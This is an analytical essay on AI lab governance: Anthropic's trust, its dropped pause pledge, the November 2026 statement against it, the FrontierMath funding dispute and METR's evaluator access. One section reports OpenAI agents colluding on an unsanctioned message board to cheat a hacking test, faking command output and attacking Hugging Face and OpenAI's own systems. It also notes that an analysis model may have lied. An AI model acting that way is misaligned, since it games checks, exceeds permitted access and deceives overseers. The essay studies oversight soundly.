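In 2024, Stein-Perlman, who had thought little of OpenAI's promise of computing power, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything investors disliked. His argument was based on the trust's terms and would have applied even without OpenAI's board crisis.

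Anthropic took about two years to give a clearer answer. In the autumn of 2026, loops read the company's amended charter, which gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. But a separate trust agreement was still secret, and loops presumed it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint a few days before the S-1 appeared. Its article, republished in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed.

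Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the founders' usual voting rule applies, four of the seven founders would be enough, along with the employees. Public investors could not change the trust even if they all opposed it.

This deals with much of Stein-Perlman's worry about investors, but it raises another about insiders. The trust is meant to check Anthropic's leaders, but they can override it if their staff agree. OpenAI's nonprofit directors were better protected on paper, since neither the staff nor the founders had a vote that could overrule them. According to KSL, Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying it needs flexibility in case circumstances change. That is reasonable up to a point, since a handful of trustees who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions, and nobody could correct them without some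 override.

### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Three years to the week after Altman's dismissal, Stokel-Walker explicitly compared Anthropic with OpenAI and asked who at Anthropic can say no when its commercial interests conflict with its mission. One way to test this is to imagine the trust's directors doing what OpenAI's directors did.

If the four directors decided they could no longer believe what Dario Amodei told them, they could dismiss him by four votes to three, without the help of an insider like Sutskever. The founders could not use the general vote to remove the four, because only the trust can do that. But if one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would be three to three. Under the charter in force before the IPO, a chief executive with a conflict of interest could not break a tie, and Amodei would presumably have such a conflict, but the motion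 would still fail for lack of a majority. It would also fail if all the seats were filled but one of the four hesitated to vote for it.

OpenAI's employees defeated its board by signing a letter that threatened their departure. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have votes. If the same proportion of them sided with the founders as signed the letter at OpenAI, they could overrule the trust without anyone resigning.

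The employees' votes normally protect the trust, because the founders cannot overrule it alone and many employees may have joined Anthropic for its mission. The protection is weakest when the chief executive is popular and the directors have not explained themselves, as was the case at OpenAI.

Resigning in protest, as Brockman did, could backfire on Anthropic's founders, who would do better to stay and use their votes. If five of them left Anthropic and gave up their places in the founders' joint company, their special share would disappear 90 days later. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

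It would also be much harder for one competitor to hire all of Anthropic's staff. Microsoft expected to pay about $25 billion for OpenAI's staff when OpenAI was worth $86 billion. Anthropic's valuation at the IPO was about 17 times as high, so a similar offer might cost more than $400 billion. This estimate is crude because employees who can sell their shares on the stock market need less compensation for leaving. They might also go to several companies instead of one.

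**Investors.** Anthropic's governance structure gives investors very little formal power. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of the company, but their shares carry no general vote, and the founders can outvote all the Class A holders. Investors would gain influence if the founders split over the dismissal, because the founders' share would then follow the Class A votes. Those votes would still decide only the three board seats that the trust does not control.

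OpenAI's investors had no votes either. They won by offering jobs and delaying a sale of employees' shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance. No single investor could delay share sales in a listed company, but the share price would show everyone how much the dismissal was costing. A fall of 20 percent from the IPO valuation would wipe out $300 billion. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million and might blame the directors. The directors could lawfully accept such a loss for the sake of the mission, but their employees would not have to.

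**Cloud suppliers.** During OpenAI's crisis, Microsoft was its computing supplier, its largest investor and the company offering jobs to all its staff. Anthropic is less dependent on any one supplier. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all provide it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. According to Zinner, Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from its IPO and a concurrent private share sale, compared with $70.7 billion in payments due in the year from 30 September 2026. It could therefore meet more than a year of those commitments even if outside financing stopped.

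After that it would be more exposed, because its commitments come to roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Contracts filed with the S-1 also let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If engineers left and customers followed them, Anthropic might miss those targets and could lose the funding without Google taking sides. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used such contracts to put pressure on the company. Anthropic's protection here comes from its cash and its variety of suppliers, not from the trust.

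OpenAI's directors published two short statements and left their opponents to explain the rest. Anthropic's trust can elect directors, but that does not ensure they would investigate more thoroughly or explain themselves better. US securities rules would force Anthropic to announce a chief executive's dismissal promptly, but not to publish the evidence behind it.

Directors building a case would have some help. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so two directors chosen by the trust are well placed to ask questions. Before the IPO, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But OpenAI's directors mostly complained about what Altman had told people, and notice of a model transfer would not have revealed that.

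Former employees would be natural witnesses, so Anthropic's exit agreements would matter a great deal. If those agreements forbade criticism, as OpenAI's did until May 2024, the directors could have as little public support as OpenAI's board had. California's SB 53 would not free former employees bound by such agreements to defend the directors in the press.

The directors might also prefer to stop a single release rather than dismiss the chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to its board about releasing a dangerous model. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has written authority to halt a release. A board can normally give its chief executive orders, so Anthropic's directors probably could stop a release, but they might have to threaten dismissal to enforce the decision.

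### Lobbying

Other criticisms of Anthropic, such as those of its lobbying, have little to do with who sits on its board. In 2024 the company asked for changes to SB 1047 before cautiously favouring it, and some independent safety people thought Anthropic had weakened the bill. The dispute moved to Congress in October 2026, after someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was among those who argued with Anthropic about the draft, and Dario Amodei replied to him personally.

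The argument for a single federal law is reasonable, since a company that must satisfy 50 states may spend a lot on paperwork that makes nobody safer, and a state cannot easily deal with risks to national security. But the only laws of this kind in force were state laws, and Congress had repeatedly failed to pass one. Replacing the state laws with a weaker federal one would leave the public less protected and save Anthropic money. People who already distrusted the company could see this as self-interest, and those who trusted it could see it as a clumsy attempt at compromise. A month later, Amodei published a legislative plan with requirements that went well beyond paperwork, including delays that would slow his own company.

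### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause even if competitors carried on. The trust gained the right to elect a board majority that month, but Narasimhan had not yet joined, so a majority chosen by the trust cannot have approved the change.

The argument for dropping such a promise is about competition. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a company it considers less careful. If Anthropic pauses for six months and the competitor doesn't, the competitor ends up three months ahead, and the world may be in more danger than if Anthropic had continued. An agreement that stops both companies avoids the problem, and Amodei has asked for a law that would do this.

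But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the promise. A commitment to pause is valuable because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company, so one that the company can withdraw at that point is hard to rely on. Outsiders also have to wonder which of Anthropic's other promises depend on what competitors do.

The S-1 makes a unilateral pause look even less likely. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI (recursive self-improvement), and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. That conclusion is a little too sweeping, since Amodei later said the company had delayed a stage of training by six weeks, but the delay was voluntary.

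The events at OpenAI caused neither the lobbying nor the February decision, but the decision supports the lesson Toner and McCauley drew from those events, that a company's self-restraint gives way under commercial pressure. Anthropic had kept its founders, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its reputation for caution, and it still concluded that it could not promise to stop development alone.

### The statement of November 2026

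On 18 November 2026, the day before the IPO, a group of scientists, lawyers, executives and campaigners published the three-sentence *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI or that a few might use it to gain too much power. They also accuse it of using safety as a brand to attract investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

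The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement. Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says that CAIS led the effort and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), says only that CAIS had "joined a rare coalition", which makes its role sound smaller. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the newsletter, was among the safety experts whom OpenAI's old board had considered as directors in 2023.

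The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some, such as Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long worried about AI. Others had taken part in disputes over OpenAI, including Gary Marcus and Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer for the twelve former employees. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also noted the signature of Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to develop faster.

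Soares and Verdon are unlikely to agree about what Anthropic should do instead. The statement recommends no policy, which made it easier for both to support. People can sign because they fear the superhuman AI that Anthropic is racing to build, or because they want faster progress and object to Anthropic asking the government for rules. The range of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but weaker evidence for any particular charge. At least one signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

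The charges differ in strength. In its own filing, Anthropic warns of catastrophic risks to humanity and presents AI that improves AI as central to its business, which supports the first charge. For the weakened pledges, the organisers cite the February decision on pauses, Constantin reports. The complaint about self-serving regulation has some support in the leaked bill's treatment of state law, but it fits less well with Amodei's requests for pre-release testing and government power to block training. Much of the statement would apply equally to Anthropic's rivals, as the signers partly concede in its introduction by saying that they are in the same race. The signers' specific complaint about Anthropic is that it trades on a reputation for safety.

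Amodei's case for the company is still the "Race to the Top", which he defended in his essay of 30 November. He could add that the evaluation group METR agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, though mostly because the models' abilities were limited. The signers could accept both points and still object that the company is working to make its models more capable.

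Mowshowitz, writing three weeks before the statement, thought a company could be the best available option and still not be good enough. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think competence and concern can solve the problems of AI safety, and much worse to those who think the problems are harder than that. The word "safe" in the statement could refer to either standard. If it means safer than competitors, the signers offer no evidence against Anthropic, but if it means safe enough to build AI that improves itself, Anthropic would have to prove something no company has yet proved.

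The statement mentions neither the trust nor OpenAI's board. The signers object to what Anthropic is building and how it describes itself. Giving the trustees more protection would not resolve that objection, because they might sincerely believe that racing is best for humanity. The signers also accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Investors made a similar accusation against OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they blamed effective altruists for putting an ideal ahead of a company.

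The statement did not visibly hurt the IPO. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from the public, and its shares closed at $88.91 that Friday, above the $83 the first buyers had paid. The statement showed how far apart some people in AI safety had moved since May 2023, when Amodei signed the one-sentence warning about extinction that the same nonprofit had organised.

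## Trust between laboratory staff and independent safety people

The statement against Anthropic shows what its signers think of one company, but not how much safety people inside and outside the companies trust one another. No known survey asked both groups about that trust before and after November 2023, so the evidence has to come from what people did, such as which jobs they recommended and how much they let outsiders see. On that evidence, relations got worse in 2024 and early 2025. By 2026 researchers from the two camps were working together more closely, though mostly on terms the companies set.

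### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism that advises people on how to do a lot of good with their careers. Its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work. One critic complained to its staff that some of these positions looked more like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about the companies' past conduct.

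The argument became much more public after the news of OpenAI's exit contracts. On 3 July 2024, the forum user Raemon asked 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, 2024). Raemon thought the company had been manipulative and reckless and had neglected work on existential safety, so effective altruists should not go out of their way to give it free resources. Raemon also wanted Anthropic's jobs taken down, but thought that case was less clear.

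The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed in reply that OpenAI had been manipulative, and no longer trusted it to prioritise existential safety. After news stories about a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. The manager would not remove those, because the job board was meant to help people work on important problems or gain useful experience, and a listing did not endorse the employer. Some of the jobs listed were at organisations whose mission the manager disagreed with.

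Critics answered that a listing looks like an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intends, because people who trust the organisation will see OpenAI on its job board and conclude that it is a good place to work. One organiser of local AI safety groups considered not recommending 80,000 Hours again until it at least added warnings.

The critics were probably right about how readers would take the listings, and a warning beside each one would have dealt with much of their complaint. But the choice of which jobs to keep was sensible. Someone who distrusts OpenAI's leaders can still want its models protected from theft. The direct safety jobs are harder to defend, because their value depends on the company's support, and OpenAI had just closed the Superalignment team without giving it the computing power it had promised.

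80,000 Hours tightened its job listings after the revelations of spring 2024, half a year after the board crisis. This timing suggests that the revelations hurt OpenAI's standing with its likely recruits more than Altman's return had.

80,000 Hours' general advice on working at leading AI companies has stayed cautiously favourable. Its undated career review *Should you work at a leading AI company?* calls such work an important option that could reduce the risk of catastrophe, teach valuable skills and let people influence a company's governance and security. The review also warns that some jobs could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid certain roles.

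A more recent 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, urges people who already work at these companies to use their "rare expertise and influence" while they still have it. One of its examples is current OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are people whose influence came after they left: Jade Leung, who went to the British government's AI institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a nonprofit.

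### OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath

Independent safety people need reliable measurements of what AI can do, and Epoch AI, a research group, supplies many of them. In 2024 it created FrontierMath, a test of new, unpublished mathematics problems whose answers models could not have seen in training. Models such as GPT-4 scored below 2 percent. In December, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25 percent.

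OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test, but its contract barred Epoch AI from saying so until around the day OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI then added an acknowledgement to its paper. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI drew attention to this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

The contractor objected that people should know, before they agree to do work, whether it might help a company make its models more capable. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. According to the LessWrong post, as reported by The Decoder, they still did not know about OpenAI's involvement after the o3 announcement, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of them told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's privileged access.

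Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised on LessWrong: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, and admitted that its own communication had not been clear enough.

OpenAI also had access to much of the material. Epoch AI planned a "holdout set" of problems that it would withhold from OpenAI to check the company's scores. But according to a timeline by the forum user bruce, the project's leader pointed out that this set did not exist yet.

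Readers had taken FrontierMath for an independent test, and they could not allow for a financial tie they did not know about, though none of this shows that o3's score was false. As with the exit contracts, OpenAI had used a confidentiality clause to keep a relationship secret. Epoch AI, however, could have refused the terms, and it was the one that had to apologise to its contributors. The affair therefore gave people a reason to question independent researchers as well as OpenAI.

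### What METR could see and publish

The evaluation group METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem by taking no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. Its work with the companies has grown quickly. METR's *Updates*, an incomplete list of its publications, includes two reviews of companies' models or safety work in 2025 and eight between March and early November 2026. Trust may not be the only reason for the increase, since the companies may have wanted more outside scrutiny because their models had become more dangerous. The terms of the work varied considerably, as three of the 2026 projects show.

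After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, work at its offices for a total of six days. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, whom OpenAI's old board had considered as a director in 2023. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their unedited reasoning.

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. In more than 7 percent of the records, agents had faked the output of a command. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent".

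Under their agreement with OpenAI, the researchers examined almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July, although agents had used such message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after the 13th. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI could also redact their report. They stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, according to the opening reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

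METR's investigators had no access to the internal model responsible for most of the activity. To get through so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their warning that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

On LessWrong, one reader was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but thought it far too small and narrow, and was reminded of the inquiry into Altman's conduct that followed the board crisis. The comparison is fair on scope, since in both cases the organisation under examination limited the questions. But METR and Redwood published a detailed report, while WilmerHale, which ran the Altman inquiry, never wrote one. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice when they needed more data, although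 it had planned for only two days of work on site.

In October METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Beth Barnes, one of the three reviewers, used to work at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it.

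Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The veto evidently did not stop them from criticizing the report, but it still weakens the evidence somewhat, because the public might never see a review that a company had vetoed.

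That same month Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that publishing some safety information would help competitors or criminals, so outsiders with deep access should examine that information and report their conclusions.

The first results appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed in general terms what it had to leave out.

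| METR's work in 2026 | What the evaluators saw | What the company could do | What it redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI investigation, August | About 1,300 agent records, over six days on site | Limit the questions; redact | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Anthropic risk report, October | The internal report only | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public information | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

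The third project gave METR the most access but left readers least able to check what it saw. This trade-off is likely to persist because a company has more to protect when evaluators see its research methods. Deeper access can therefore make evaluators better informed while requiring the public to take more on trust.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity before the November assessment, Cotra (2026) argued against relying on evaluators' judgement in this way. She thought outsiders would have to trust that groups like METR were not lying, but should see enough evidence to form their own views. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable.

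Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not restrain Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some company staff. Accountants would generally have to recuse themselves from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

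The social objection would also have applied to Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board in 2017. Such ties do not seem to have softened METR's October review, but readers can judge that only because METR published its criticisms. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass a company but cannot give it orders, and only a law could give METR a right to remain.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

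On 28 July 2026, a month before METR's report on OpenAI, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

For years, independent safety people had wanted governments to be able to slow AI. Now a large number of company staff had asked for something similar, before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown that September, a call Altman supported. In 2024, by contrast, only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously.

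However, the two letters asked for different things. The Right to Warn signers wanted freedom to criticise their employers. The later letter asked for a government effort to pace the whole industry, which would not put any signer's company at a disadvantage, so signing it challenged management less. It is good evidence that many insiders and outsiders now agree about policy, but weaker evidence that they trust each other, since people can want the same law because they distrust the companies it would bind.

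### Distrust of companies and of their staff

Many critics have tried to judge a company separately from its employees. Raemon conceded that it might make sense for some individuals to work at OpenAI. The manager of the job board had lost confidence in the company but still hoped talented people would take its safety jobs. A reader of the Hugging Face investigation said it should not be called independent because OpenAI had so much control over it, but praised the researchers and criticized only OpenAI.

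Company staff sometimes extend the same courtesy to their critics. In the October 2026 argument over Anthropic's draft bill, Nathan Calvin published a list of nine complaints about the company. One was that it had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that Claude's attacks on outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

Dario Amodei replied that Calvin's comments came from "a constructive, honest place" and that harsh daily criticism of a company as large as Anthropic was healthy. According to Mowshowitz, he conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters on Calvin's list better. He defended the rest and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei had a commercial reason to be gracious a month before Anthropic's IPO. Even so, his public reply gave other people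 claims they could check, while OpenAI's subpoena to Calvin did not.

Distrust of a company sometimes spreads to its staff, whether because of secret obligations such as OpenAI's exit contracts or because colleagues have left. In the discussion of the Hugging Face investigation, one commenter doubted that OpenAI had thought about how its treatment of a misbehaving model might influence later ones, because the people who would have considered this had "mostly quit by now". The number of safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 gives this reasoning some support. If those with the gravest doubts left first, the remaining staff would be more confident in OpenAI on average. But this would not show whether they are honest or good at their jobs, and some may have stayed because they were worried.

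### Whether to join a company

A recruit who is easy to replace does little harm by speeding a company up, but also does little good. If the next-best candidate for a safety job would do 90 percent as much good, taking the job adds only the remaining 10 percent. This weakens an argument often made by people who favour joining, that the company will fill its jobs anyway, so it is better that the person hired cares about safety. A participant in the 80,000 Hours dispute made roughly this argument.

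A better argument is that the most dangerous systems are inside the companies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The outside investigators could read the model's reasoning but could not question it or test how it behaved in other circumstances. OpenAI cut off its own researchers' access to the model after the incident, but some of them had been able to work with it before. As companies use more unreleased models to develop new ones, outsiders will hear about many problems only after the damage, if at all. A researcher inside might notice them in time and persuade colleagues to act, as OpenAI's researchers apparently did before the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

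The strongest argument on the other side is that the company decides what happens to a safety researcher's work. It can refuse computing power, keep the findings secret or use them mainly to make a product easier to sell. Meanwhile, the researcher's reputation reassures customers, regulators and new recruits. Colleagues, shares and confidentiality agreements make it harder to object, and the 2023 staff letter showed how few people will hold out when nearly all their colleagues have chosen a side. Independent researchers see less, but they can publish what they find and the company can't fire them.

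The disagreement is mainly about how often an employee will do something that a replacement would not, such as blocking a release or warning the public. The answer depends more on the job and the person than on the general merits of working at AI companies. The case for joining is fairly strong for a security specialist, or for a safety researcher with a clear project and the means to leave. It is much weaker for an engineer whose main task is to make models more capable, and for anyone who could not afford to risk most of their family's wealth to speak freely, as Kokotajlo did.
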